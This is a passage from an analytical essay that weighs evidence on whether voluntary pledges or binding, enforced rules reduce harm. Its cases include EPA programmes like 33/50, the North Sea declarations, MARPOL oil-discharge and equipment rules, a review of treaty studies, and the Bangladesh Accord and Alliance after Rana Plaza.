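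Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied companies in 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join a voluntary program in 1991, and attributed the fall in emissions up to 1995 to a trend independent of the program.

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. The EPA measured progress from 1988 but did not invite companies to join until 1991. Suppose a company released 100 tonnes in 1988 and 75 tonnes in 1991. It could join with three-quarters of the first goal already achieved and take credit for the whole reduction. If it then kept cutting at the same pace, its emissions would continue to fall even if the programme had no effect. Vidovic and Khanna found, as Coglianese and Nash report, that companies made most of the reductions credited to the programme before it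 began.

Another part of the reduction came from binding law. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol. When Gamper-Rabindran excluded those two in a 2006 study, the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, the study found that participants' emissions ended up higher.

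Researchers also disagree about which plants to compare. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) examined 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, and found that those that made their own commitment did no better than the rest. Bi and Khanna, in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), found that participants cut releases significantly faster, though the effect was weaker when they used data on companies' participation. An earlier version of their work included plants whose parent companies had stayed out. A comparison within participating companies would not show the effect if headquarters pushed all of its plants to improve. When other companies are included, a difference in management can look like an effect of the programme.

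The programme may also have been more closely tied to enforcement than it appeared. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the EPA's assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would not be inspected less for joining or scrutinised more for refusing. But participants later received fewer inspections and enforcement actions, according to Coglianese and Nash. Innes and Sam found that the programme reduced emissions, mainly in 1991 and 1992. Some companies may have cut pollution in those years to improve their standing with the agency that inspected them.

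These studies are consistent with a modest effect in the programme's first years, but the 28 percent estimate is probably too high, because other researchers could trace gains in the industry it covers to the ozone rules. Emissions had also been falling for several years before the period it covers.

### Other voluntary programmes

Most other programmes have a similar or weaker record. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007, and a trade-press report, Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), describes participants' performance as disappointing. Darnall blamed weak goals and said some companies received credit for joining without keeping to the terms. Pooling reduces the risk of being misled by chance results, but it cannot correct for a selection effect that the original studies did not remove.

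The EPA's flagship programme, the National Environmental Performance Track, was supposed to admit only leaders in environmental performance. Plants had to promise improvements beyond what the law required. In return, they received public recognition, looser hazardous-waste standards and low priority for routine inspections. According to Coglianese and Nash, the agency's inspector general found that many members had missed their commitments. Some had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

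Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of plants that could have applied. Coglianese and Nash see this as part of a general pattern they call a "participation paradox", in which agencies attach demanding entry conditions to valuable rewards, so the programmes that offer the most attract the fewest members. Their comparison of members with similar plants outside the programme suggests that members' managers cared more about having an environmental identity and displaying it to others. Such managers might well have improved their plants without it.

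Morgenstern and Pizer edited a book of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan and summarised them in Resources. The estimated effects ranged from zero to 28 percent, with the highest for 33/50. Programmes on energy and climate typically had effects of about 5 percent. The effect of Climate Wise, an EPA programme for industrial greenhouse gases, disappeared after two years. German cement makers improved their fuel efficiency under a voluntary declaration at about the same rate as in the previous two decades.

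Stronger incentives had less effect on the average participant than might be expected. Denmark refunded almost all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an efficiency agreement, and made them repay it if they broke the agreement. Evaluations found savings of 2 to 8 percent. The repayment penalty made the scheme partly binding, so its small effect suggests that sanctions do not always change behaviour much. The agreements required firms to carry out measures that would pay for themselves quickly enough, which limited the possible savings even if every firm complied fully.

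### Fines and the threat of law

Research on enforcement finds larger effects, though on a different measure. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward estimated that one additional fine for breaking US water-pollution rules reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant.

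Suppose 9 of a state's 300 plants are breaking the rules and the regulator fines one of them. If the fine changed only that plant's conduct, 8 would still be in violation a year later. At the rate Shimshack and Ward found, the number would fall to 3. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since managers at other plants learn from the fine that the regulator will act. In the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL*, the fine raises every manager's estimate of *p*, the chance of punishment. Members of a voluntary scheme that never expels anyone learn that the scheme will not act against violations.

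But a two-thirds drop in violations doesn't mean that pollution fell by two-thirds. Roughly 98 percent of the plants in this line of research already complied with the limit on suspended solids, one of the main pollutants, so there were few violations to prevent. A 5 percent cut in pollution across an entire industry could remove more pollution than the drop in violations did. The result also measures the effect of one more fine under an existing law, not the effect of replacing a pledge with a law.

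Enforcement can, however, reduce discharges even from plants that already comply. Discharges vary from day to day, so a plant that wants to avoid an accidental violation has to aim well below the limit. Equipment that controls one pollutant may also reduce another. Economists have found that enforcement increases this over-compliance, which counts against the idea that companies do only what the law requires.

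The threat of a new law can reduce emissions too, as Segerson and Miceli's model predicts. The EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals under the Clean Air Act before it launched 33/50. Coglianese and Nash report larger reductions in states where environmental groups had more members, perhaps because companies there saw regulation as more likely. Strong local groups could also have pressured companies directly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

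In a study of metal finishers, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, found no robust evidence that joining the EPA's Strategic Goals Program significantly reduced emissions. Their measure of the threat of regulation, however, was correlated with reductions among both participants and non-participants. According to a summary in Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, the journal version of the study found that participants did no better than non-participants at first but made relatively greater progress in later years. The threat of regulation remained a significant factor for both groups.

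If a threat affects members and non-members alike, comparing the two groups will not reveal its effect. Griffiths and colleagues were able to look for such an effect in Ohio, where the state environmental agency invited 100 of the largest emitters to join its Tox-Minus Initiative in 2007. Of these, 44 accepted, and 9 other plants that reported to the inventory joined. Participants chose their own five-year goals, and the recruitment material did not mention regulation.

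Griffiths and colleagues matched plants on their characteristics before the programme and compared how their emissions changed afterwards. Plants that received an invitation significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. The regulator's letter informed companies that they were on a list of the state's biggest polluters, which was true whether or not they signed the pledge. But participants cut emissions covered by the Clean Air Act more than non-participants did, so the pledge may have had some effect where binding rules already applied.

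Part of the invitation's apparent effect could be regression to the mean. Ohio chose plants because their emissions were high in 2005, and some of them had probably just had an unusually bad year, so their emissions would have fallen without a letter.

### Pollutants that no law covers

Defenders of voluntary programmes can fairly object that many of these comparisons are between a pledge and a law that did not exist. Governments have often used such programmes for pollutants they could not yet regulate, including many toxic releases in the early 1990s and greenhouse gases later. An agency can usually start one without new legislation. When a law is years away or has no chance of passing, the alternative to a 5 percent reduction may be no reduction.

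They can also point to high participation. Britain's climate agreements covered about 12,000 sites, almost all of those eligible, and about 16,000 businesses participate in the Energy Star label for efficient products. A programme's total effect depends on the share of pollution it covers and the average reduction among participants. The companies in 33/50 produced about 60 percent of the targeted emissions. If the programme had led each of them to cut its releases by 28 percent, the national total would have fallen by about 17 percent. A 5 percent cut by each company would have reduced the total by 3 percent.

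Voluntary programmes do not usually recruit widely, however. In 2006 the EPA's 11 greenhouse-gas programmes together had about 2,900 member businesses, which the inspector general concluded was too few to reduce emissions meaningfully. Britain also had an energy tax alongside its agreements, so their high membership is weak evidence of how many businesses would join if they were only invited.

Evidence for the argument from missing laws is also hard to get, because where no law limits a pollutant, there is often no law requiring companies to report it either. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry of companies' greenhouse-gas reductions. According to Coglianese and Nash, participants reported selectively and claimed reductions while their total emissions rose. Griffiths and colleagues add that non-participants' emissions fell. Researchers discovered the selective reporting only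 because they could compare the companies' claims with other data.

Morgenstern and Pizer accept voluntary programmes where mandatory ones lack political support or will take a long time to introduce, but find voluntary programmes hard to defend where the public wants major changes.

Even a small reduction in emissions is worth having if the programme does not delay a law. Coglianese and Nash note the worry that it might, by giving politicians the impression that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Suppose a pledge cuts emissions by 5 percent from the first year, and a law that would cut them by 30 percent is five years away. The pledge gains 5 percentage points a year, or 25 in total, before the law arrives. Delaying the law by one year would cancel that gain, because emissions that year would be cut by 5 percent instead of 30. The Toxics Release Inventory records what members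 and non-members emitted, but researchers cannot tell from it when Congress would have acted if nobody had made a pledge.

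## Non-binding declarations and binding treaties on sea pollution

The American programmes added pledges to existing law, so they can't show how non-binding promises compare with binding rules on the same subject. Governments around the North Sea used both, joining binding conventions in the 1970s and issuing non-binding declarations from 1984. They cut pollution more after the declarations.

### The North Sea declarations

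The Oslo Convention of 1972 dealt with dumping at sea, and the Paris Convention of 1974 dealt with pollution from land. Both covered the whole North-East Atlantic and were legally binding, but they were imprecise. They left specific measures to commissions of member governments, which agreed on few strict ones.

Ministers from the North Sea states began meeting separately in Bremen in 1984. OSPAR's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987) records that at their second conference, in London in November 1987, they agreed on a "comprehensive and detailed set of protective measures", ranging from river pollution to waste incineration at sea. The best-known commitment was to cut inputs of nutrients and hazardous substances by about half between 1985 and 1995. Governments also published progress reports, the first after two years. By the mid-1990s they had roughly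 halved their phosphorus inputs and cut many hazardous substances, but they missed the target for nitrogen, which comes mainly from farms.

*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares the North Sea case with agreements on air pollution and fisheries subsidies. It finds that governments accept ambitious terms more easily when these are not legally binding. It attributes this more to flexibility than to ministers being able to skip ratification or ignore the costs. The organisers of a non-binding process can choose which countries take part and which industries to concentrate on. The North Sea conferences, for example, did not need the consent of Spain and Portugal, which belonged to the conventions but have no North Sea coast.

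The declarations then affected the binding rules. Skjærseth and colleagues found that ambitious non-binding commitments put pressure on reluctant governments in negotiations over binding ones, provided that the issue was prominent and governments broadly agreed about the risks. According to *Protecting the North-East Atlantic* (Skjærseth, 2006), the North Sea conferences sped up decisions under the conventions and in the European Union. In 1991 the EU adopted binding directives on urban sewage and on nitrates from farming, so some of the cuts that followed the London declaration were required by law.

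Most of the evidence in the three cases favoured hard law once governments had to carry out what they had agreed. Skjærseth and colleagues attribute this partly to governments negotiating and preparing binding rules more thoroughly, which makes behaviour more likely to change unless negotiators water down the targets. Intrusive verification also explains part of the difference, but governments can build that into a non-binding agreement too. The declarations may therefore have been better than laws at getting governments to agree to large cuts, but worse at getting them to make those cuts.

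A study of air pollution shows that overlapping law can make a weaker agreement look effective. Tveit's *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compared changes in emissions under the Sofia Protocol, a United Nations agreement on nitrogen oxides, with changes under an EU directive. The protocol's apparent effect came from the directive, probably because the EU can enforce its rules. The study describes the protocol as "soft", but it is a treaty that binds its parties, and it was weak because it lacked enforcement.

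Public pressure could explain both the declarations and the cuts. *Regime, the State and Society* (Andresen, Skjaerseth and Wettestad, 1995) links the stricter environmental agreements of the period to a "greening" of public opinion that began in the mid-1980s. Voters who wanted a cleaner sea would have pushed ministers both to sign declarations and to build sewage works. In that case, some of the cuts would have happened without any declaration.

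The baseline is also a problem, as it was with the 33/50 programme. The targets counted reductions from 1985, two years before ministers adopted them, and governments had already started some of the measures. Andresen and colleagues suspected that governments in general choose convenient baseline years to hide poor implementation.

The declaration set the same percentage cut and deadline for phosphorus and nitrogen, and governments faced the same voters on both. They could remove much of the phosphorus by treating sewage and changing detergents, but cutting nitrogen meant changing how farmers worked. The comparison is only a partial test, but neither the declaration nor public concern was enough to achieve the harder cut in nitrogen.

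The conferences also lost momentum. Hagebro (2006), in *Are the International North Sea Conferences making progress?*, credits the Bremen meeting with a major impact but doubts that the last few declarations added further impetus. This counts against the view that percentage targets made the difference, since Bremen came three years before them. At the 2006 conference in Gothenburg, ministers had no plans for another. According to OSPAR's *North Sea Conferences*, they invited the OSPAR Commission to follow up on their commitments. The Commission runs the binding convention that replaced the Oslo and Paris treaties.

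### Two rules for the same tankers

Tanker owners obeyed one international rule on oil pollution much more than another. Both rules were binding and part of the same treaty, so the difference cannot be due to their legal force.

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker used to fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4 percent of the oil, or 400 tons on an average ship, had stuck to the inside of the tanks, and the captain pumped it into the sea with the water. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

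The treaty, known as MARPOL, limits these discharges in three ways. Within 50 miles of the coast, the water must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship may release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage it may release no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity, which for the average ship would be about 7 tons instead of 400.

MARPOL also requires equipment on oil tankers. Segregated ballast tanks keep seawater out of the cargo tanks, and crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

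Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, even though the industry much preferred the limits and owners had financial reasons to follow them and evade the equipment rule. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and brought the owner no economic benefit. Careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage, because less oil went overboard.

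| | Discharge limits | Equipment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to break the rule | Every voyage | Mainly when the owner orders or refits the ship |
| Who can see a breach | Air and naval patrols at sea, and inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Inspectors during construction and in any port |
| Who can act | Courts of the state that detects the breach or of the ship's flag state, depending on the limit | Any state that detects the breach |
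| What they can do | Prosecute | Prosecute, or detain the ship |

A captain could break the discharge limits at night, far from land. If a patrol aircraft found a slick, its crew still had to show which ship had left it and, in the open ocean, that the ship had released more than 60 litres per mile. Only the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship, could then prosecute. Mitchell notes that countries with strong shipping interests had little desire to regulate the industry.

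The limit for the whole voyage was easier to check in principle, because a tanker that arrived to load oil with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its washings on the way. But the inspectors who could see the tanks worked for oil-exporting countries, which had little to gain from delaying their customers over oil that might wash up on other countries' beaches.

The equipment rule had none of these difficulties. Inspectors could check at any port whether a tanker had the required ballast tanks, so a country that cared about its coast could inspect the ship itself and detain it without waiting for the flag state to act. If a tanker earned a hypothetical $30,000 a day, ten days in port would cost its owner $300,000, even if no court imposed a fine.

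Owners paid for segregated tanks once, when the ship was built, whereas complying with the discharge limits took effort from the crew on every voyage. To avoid paying for the tanks, an owner had to find a shipyard willing to build a tanker that any port might detain. In the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL*, the equipment had a high cost, *C*, but a breach was almost certain to be discovered and the loss from detention was large. For the discharge limits, *C* was low, but so was the chance of punishment, *p*.

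Some tanker operators broke a rule that could save $17,000 a voyage, probably because the saving did not always go to the people who did the work. Mitchell reports that oil companies liked the limit for the whole voyage because it forced independent tanker owners to conserve oil they would otherwise dump. An independent owner carrying someone else's oil had less reason to care how much stuck to the tanks.

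Segregated tanks brought their owners no economic benefit, so few would have installed them without the rule. High compliance is therefore good evidence that the rule changed owners' behaviour. The adoption of crude oil washing is weaker evidence, because washing leaves more oil to sell and some owners might have adopted it anyway.

Mitchell argues that the difference in compliance must come from the design of the two rules, because both applied to the same countries over the same period and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. But the rules did not have equally strong political support. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the issue and had much more power. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rule and accepted it largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls,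 which would have cost even more. Owners may have complied partly because they feared what the United States would do if they didn't, in which case the difference reflects regulatory threat as well as design.

Full compliance with the discharge limits would have almost eliminated this kind of pollution, at a lower cost than the equipment, but illegal dumping continued. In 2002 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited an estimate that ships' illegal routine discharges each year exceeded eight times the oil that the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in Alaska in 1989. Governments also tightened the limit in the open ocean from 60 to 30 litres per mile, according to a treaty database at the University of Oregon. A lower limit does not make it easier for patrols to catch ships discharging oil at night.

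### A review of 224 treaty studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) reviews quantitative research on treaties among three or more countries. Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, led the ten-year review. He says in Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact.

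The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so the team converted the results to a common statistical scale before pooling them. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons by policy field and by enforcement mechanism, so the team is less likely to have searched the data for striking patterns. Mathieu Poirier, one of Hoffman's co-authors, told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

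*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and the studies associated it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. This selection effect, similar to the one in voluntary pollution schemes, could make a harmless treaty look harmful.

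The team also compared four ways of getting governments to comply with treaties. Outside trade and finance, treaties seemed to work better when they included enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the result on enforcement therefore depends on only two environmental treaties. If these two succeeded because their targets were cheap to meet, the result would overstate the effect of enforcement.

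The categories also fit the tanker case badly. Poirier and Hoffman's examples of enforcement are penalties on countries, but what mattered under MARPOL was that ports could detain privately owned ships. Transparency may be necessary even if it does little by itself, because a port can't detain a ship for an undetected breach.

The common scale used to pool the studies reflects both the size of an effect and the strength of the evidence that it was not due to chance, so a small effect in a large data set can score higher than a big effect in a small one. Finding no measurable effect is also weak evidence that a treaty failed if there are few good studies of it. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may have been "insufficiently studied" and call for better research. The review did not compare treaties with non-binding declarations, so it cannot show which works better.

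Its most relevant finding is that effects were largest when studies measured them from the moment governments signed. They were smaller when measured from ratification or entry into force, when a treaty becomes binding. If legal force caused the change in behaviour, one would expect the opposite. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. But governments may also act before a duty takes effect, as companies do when they expect a law.

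### Strict terms and wide participation

Negotiators often have to choose between a strict agreement among a few countries and a weaker one among many. The North Sea ministers chose the first. Poirier and Hoffman found signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums have less effect, perhaps because governments weaken the terms until everyone can accept them. But trade bodies tend to be smaller than UN forums, so the subject of the treaties may explain some of this pattern.

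A small group of countries that agrees to a deep cut can remove more pollution than a wider agreement on a smaller cut, but only if the group produces enough of the pollution. Suppose all the countries around a sea would accept a 20 percent cut, while a smaller group would accept 50 percent. If the group produces 80 percent of the pollution, acting alone removes 40 percent of the total, twice as much as the wider agreement. If it produces only 30 percent, acting alone removes 15 percent, less than the wider agreement. The two options remove the same amount when the group produces 40 percent.

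This assumes that countries outside the group don't change their behaviour. Factories might move there to escape the stricter rules, which would reduce the gain. Or the small group might get the others to adopt the rules too, as the North Sea states did when they used their declarations to press for binding rules in the EU.

Compliance rates are a poor way to compare the two kinds of agreement, because governments may promise only what they already planned to do. A 50 percent reduction target that countries miss by 15 points may have changed their behaviour more than a 10 percent target that they all meet.

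The tanker rules avoided part of the trade-off because ships need ports. Countries that belong to MARPOL apply its standards to visiting ships even if they are registered in countries that have not joined, so an owner gains little by registering a tanker outside the treaty. A few countries with important ports can therefore impose a strict rule on owners whose governments never agreed to it.

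## Factory safety in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

Clothing brands can put pressure on factories in Bangladesh by refusing to buy from them, much as a port could detain a badly equipped tanker even if the ship's own country did nothing. For about two decades, brands used this power mainly to back voluntary codes of conduct. After the Rana Plaza building, which housed garment factories, collapsed in 2013, two groups of brands started safety programmes in Bangladesh within two months of each other. One group signed an enforceable contract with trade unions, while the other ran its own programme.

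### Codes and audits before the collapse

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building near Dhaka that contained a bank, shops and several garment factories. Large cracks appeared in it on 23 April 2013. The bank and shops closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in under pressure from their managers, and the building collapsed. James, Miles and colleagues (2018) report 1,129 dead and 2,515 injured. Five months earlier, a fire at the Tazreen factory had killed 112 people behind locked exits.

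A brand with a code of conduct usually pays an outside firm to check whether its suppliers comply, a process called a social audit. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that auditors had checked two of the Rana Plaza factories shortly before the collapse. Social auditors look mainly at issues such as pay, hours and fire exits, and few have the engineering training to judge whether a building is sound.

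The best-known evidence on audits comes from Nike, which gave the political scientist Richard Locke its records on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) found in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* that conditions at almost 80 percent of the suppliers had stayed the same or worsened over time. In related work, Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican factories and found that workers in one had better pay and more say over their work, even though the factories had similar audit scores.

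The Nike study had no comparison group of unaudited factories, so it cannot show that audits achieved nothing. Conditions might have worsened faster without them. But Nike put more money and staff into monitoring than most brands, so other brands' audits probably did no better.

Suppliers often faced few consequences for failing an audit. Donaghey and Reinecke cite Locke's later finding that brands did not always withdraw their orders. Workers could not enforce the codes either. When a labour-rights group sued Walmart in California on behalf of suppliers' workers, the company told the court that its code existed to protect it from reputational harm, which left the workers without standing to sue.

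Unions and campaigners had drafted a stronger, enforceable agreement before Rana Plaza, but it took the disaster to get enough brands to sign one. The earlier version needed four companies to take effect, and too few would join. According to the campaign group Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap contributed to the text and then announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its own suppliers instead. After the collapse, 40 brands quickly signed the new version, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

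### An enforceable contract and a brand-run programme

Unions and brands signed the contract, known as the Accord, in May 2013. That July, a group led by Gap and Walmart launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The table compares the terms of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with those of the Alliance's *Members Agreement*, and adds details of membership and practice from Donaghey and Reinecke.

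| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | More than 200 brands, two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions | 29 brands, all but one from North America; no unions |
| Who governed | Brands and unions in equal numbers, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | Four brand representatives, outside experts, an independent chair and, until 2015, the head of the factory owners' association |
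| What each brand owed | Up to $500,000 a year; a duty to make suppliers complete repairs on schedule and to agree terms that made the repairs affordable | Up to $1 million a year; a promise to have every supplier inspected and to direct repair plans; loans to suppliers were optional |
| Who inspected | Staff working under an independent chief inspector | Inspectors whom members picked from an approved list |
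| Who saw the reports | The public, within about six weeks | Members, managers and worker representatives; the public got a monthly summary and, in practice, reports online |
| What happened to a factory that failed | After warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it | Each member could decide for itself, though the Alliance did suspend factories |
| What happened to a brand that failed | A committee ruling, then arbitration that courts in its home country could enforce | Internal procedures only; members waived all claims against each other |

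The Alliance's promises were in some ways stricter than the Accord's. Its members agreed to have every factory inspected by 10 July 2014, a year after the launch. The Accord required only that the chief inspector make "all reasonable efforts" to finish inspections within two years. It also required brands to keep buying from Bangladesh for two years, but only where the business was "commercially viable", which gave them considerable discretion.

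The Alliance agreement's financial commitments were legally binding. A brand in the top tier owed $5 million over five years and paid two years' fees at the start. If it left after one year while still buying from Bangladesh, it owed the remaining $3 million. But nobody outside the Alliance could enforce its safety promises, because the agreement expressly gave no rights to third parties, including the workers.

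An enforceable contract like the Accord falls between a pledge and a statute. No government made brands sign it, but unions could take those that did to arbitration. Because brands chose whether to join, the selection effect can still distort comparisons between signatories and other brands. The Accord also had an expiry date, after which brands could leave or ask for easier terms.

The contract bound the brands but not the factory owners. The unions could enforce it against a brand, which then had to use its purchase orders as leverage to make the owner repair the building. The scheme could fail at either step, and only the first depended on the contract.

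### Two brands in arbitration

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes two claims that the unions filed against two brands, in July and October 2016. The unions accused the brands of failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and failing to ensure that suppliers could afford the work. In September 2017 the tribunal rejected the brands' argument that it should not hear the claims and planned a hearing for March 2018. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, so the tribunal never decided whether either had broken the contract.

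The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 each on average, and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. According to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018), none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs when the unions filed the claim, and every one still had at least one high-risk hazard. A year later, one factory had gone from about 50 percent of repairs completed to more than 90 percent, but many others remained near 50 percent.

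IndustriALL, one of the two unions that brought the case, chose the example. Other factories in the programme were also making repairs that year, so the case may not explain this factory's progress. The payment is easier to attribute to the contract, because the brand's suppliers were far behind after three years of the programme and the brand paid after the unions sued. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that both brands later met their settlement terms.

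Enforcement was expensive, however. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) shows that the unions had to deposit €150,000 for the two cases, and they relied on a law firm that worked for free. In five years they pursued two of about 220 brands, or roughly 1 percent. This suggests that *p*, the chance of punishment in the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL*, was small. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, which protected them from most of the reputational loss, *R*. Other brands' lawyers could still see that a tribunal would hear such a claim and that it might cost millions, but it is unclear whether any brand sped up repairs as a result.

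### Repairs, closures and expulsions

The available figures do not show that Accord factories carried out a larger share of their repairs than Alliance factories. Most of the figures in the table come from Donaghey and Reinecke. The Accord's repair rate comes from IndustriALL, and the Alliance reported its own rate when it closed.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories covered, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770 |
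| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Inspected factories referred to a government panel as possible threats to life | 34 of 1,454 | 26 of 662 |
| Share of repairs complete | 83% of the hazards from the first inspections, January 2018 | 93%, end of 2018 |

The two repair rates are from dates almost a year apart, so they do not show that the Alliance was faster. They may also be calculated differently. For example, if the Alliance left out factories it had suspended, its average excludes some of the slowest to make repairs.

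The Accord's 83 percent completion figure includes a missing fire door and a weak column as one hazard each. Its inspectors had found more than 118,500 hazards in over 1,800 factories, but only 500 factories, about 28 percent, had completed at least 90 percent of their repairs. Hepburn found that about half of the structural problems remained unfixed shortly before the 2018 deadline, and that many repairs were more than two years late. Structural failure killed people at Rana Plaza, so the 83 percent figure makes the programme look more complete than it was.

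The Alliance cut off factories equal in number to about 13 percent of those it covered, compared with 2.5 percent for the Accord. This could mean that the Alliance was stricter, that it began with worse factories or that its members were less willing to help pay for repairs. Expulsion does not itself make a building safer, since the owner may find a less demanding customer instead of fixing or closing it.

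In 2016, Donaghey and Reinecke called the absence of another major accident in a Bangladeshi garment factory the best indication that both programmes had worked. That seems too generous, because disasters as big as Rana Plaza are rare even without inspections. Three years without one is weak evidence that the programmes worked, and it doesn't show which was better. The repairs are better evidence that safety improved, though some might have happened anyway.

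When a factory closed, workers sometimes did better under the voluntary programme, the Alliance. The Accord promised them more, with up to six months' pay during a temporary closure and four months' if the factory shut for good, but it expected the factory owner to pay. At eight factories that had shut permanently, workers received the full amount in one case and two to three months' pay in three, while negotiations continued in the other four. The Alliance promised four months' pay, half from the owner and half from a fund that brands had already paid into. Workers often received part of this money within days, although it was unclear how many owners paid their half.

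The Alliance's telephone helpline received 98,580 calls between July 2014 and October 2016, and about a fifth of the reported issues concerned safety. The Accord received only 67 formal complaints up to October 2016, but it could threaten a factory with the loss of every signatory's orders. At one Dhaka factory, managers had forced nine workers to resign after their union reported that the building was carrying too much weight. The Accord ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay, and the factory did so. At another factory, the owner refused a similar order and closed the factory after the brands had to stop buying from it. The workers received severance pay but lost their jobs.

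### How much the contract can explain

About half of the Alliance's factories also supplied Accord brands. If the Accord's contract led to more repairs in those factories, it raised the Alliance's average too. Suppose every factory with an Accord customer completes 90 percent of its repairs and every other factory completes 70 percent. The Accord's average is then 90 percent and the Alliance's is 80, so comparing the two programmes would show a gap of 10 points when the real difference is 20. Alliance brands may also have pushed for repairs that the Accord counted.

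Comparing only factories that supplied one group would avoid this problem, but the brands themselves would still differ. Most Accord members were European, and almost all Alliance members were North American. Companies that accepted legal liability may have cared more about safety or been more used to dealing with unions at home. Unions were similarly rare among the two groups' suppliers at the time of the disaster, with 65 of 1,500 Accord factories and 21 of 598 Alliance factories having one.

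The Accord also changed what the Alliance did. Donaghey and Reinecke describe a process of "levelling up", in which campaigners compared the two programmes and the Alliance had to match parts of the Accord to look credible. The programmes adopted common inspection standards and accepted each other's audits of shared factories. The Alliance created a committee of labour representatives, although it was only advisory. The Alliance's *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) added a right to refuse work that put a worker's life in "imminent and serious danger". The Accord's version was broader and protected any worker with good reason to think the building was unsafe.

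The Alliance is therefore a poor guide to what brands would have done without the Accord. Gap's plan of October 2012 is a better one. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, it involved company-controlled monitoring with no transparency and no role for unions. But more than a thousand people died after Gap made that plan and before the Alliance was formed, and the public anger that followed might have pushed Gap to do more even if nobody had signed a contract.

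In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) compared garment workers with workers in other industries, rather than comparing brands. Using national labour surveys from before and after the collapse, they found that working conditions in the garment sector improved by 0.8 standard deviations relative to the other industries. This is a large effect, but it includes the effects of both programmes, a higher minimum wage and buyers' new reluctance to use small subcontractors. The result is good evidence that the response as a whole helped, but it cannot show how much the contract contributed.

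A randomised trial tested the second step, from brand to factory. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of managers and workers, but many did not comply. Working with the Alliance, Laura Boudreau randomly selected the factories, out of 84, where brands would enforce this requirement. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) reports that enforcement improved compliance and made the committees more effective, mostly in better-managed factories, without detectably reducing productivity. The law was the same for all 84 factories, so the trial comes close to isolating the effect of enforcement. The brands belonged to a voluntary programme, so brands do not need an enforceable contract to change what their suppliers do.

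But brands need a reason to put pressure on their suppliers. The Alliance's members had agreed to take part, so the trial does not show whether a reluctant brand would do the same. The contract could matter most for reluctant brands, and the two arbitration cases are the most direct evidence that it did.

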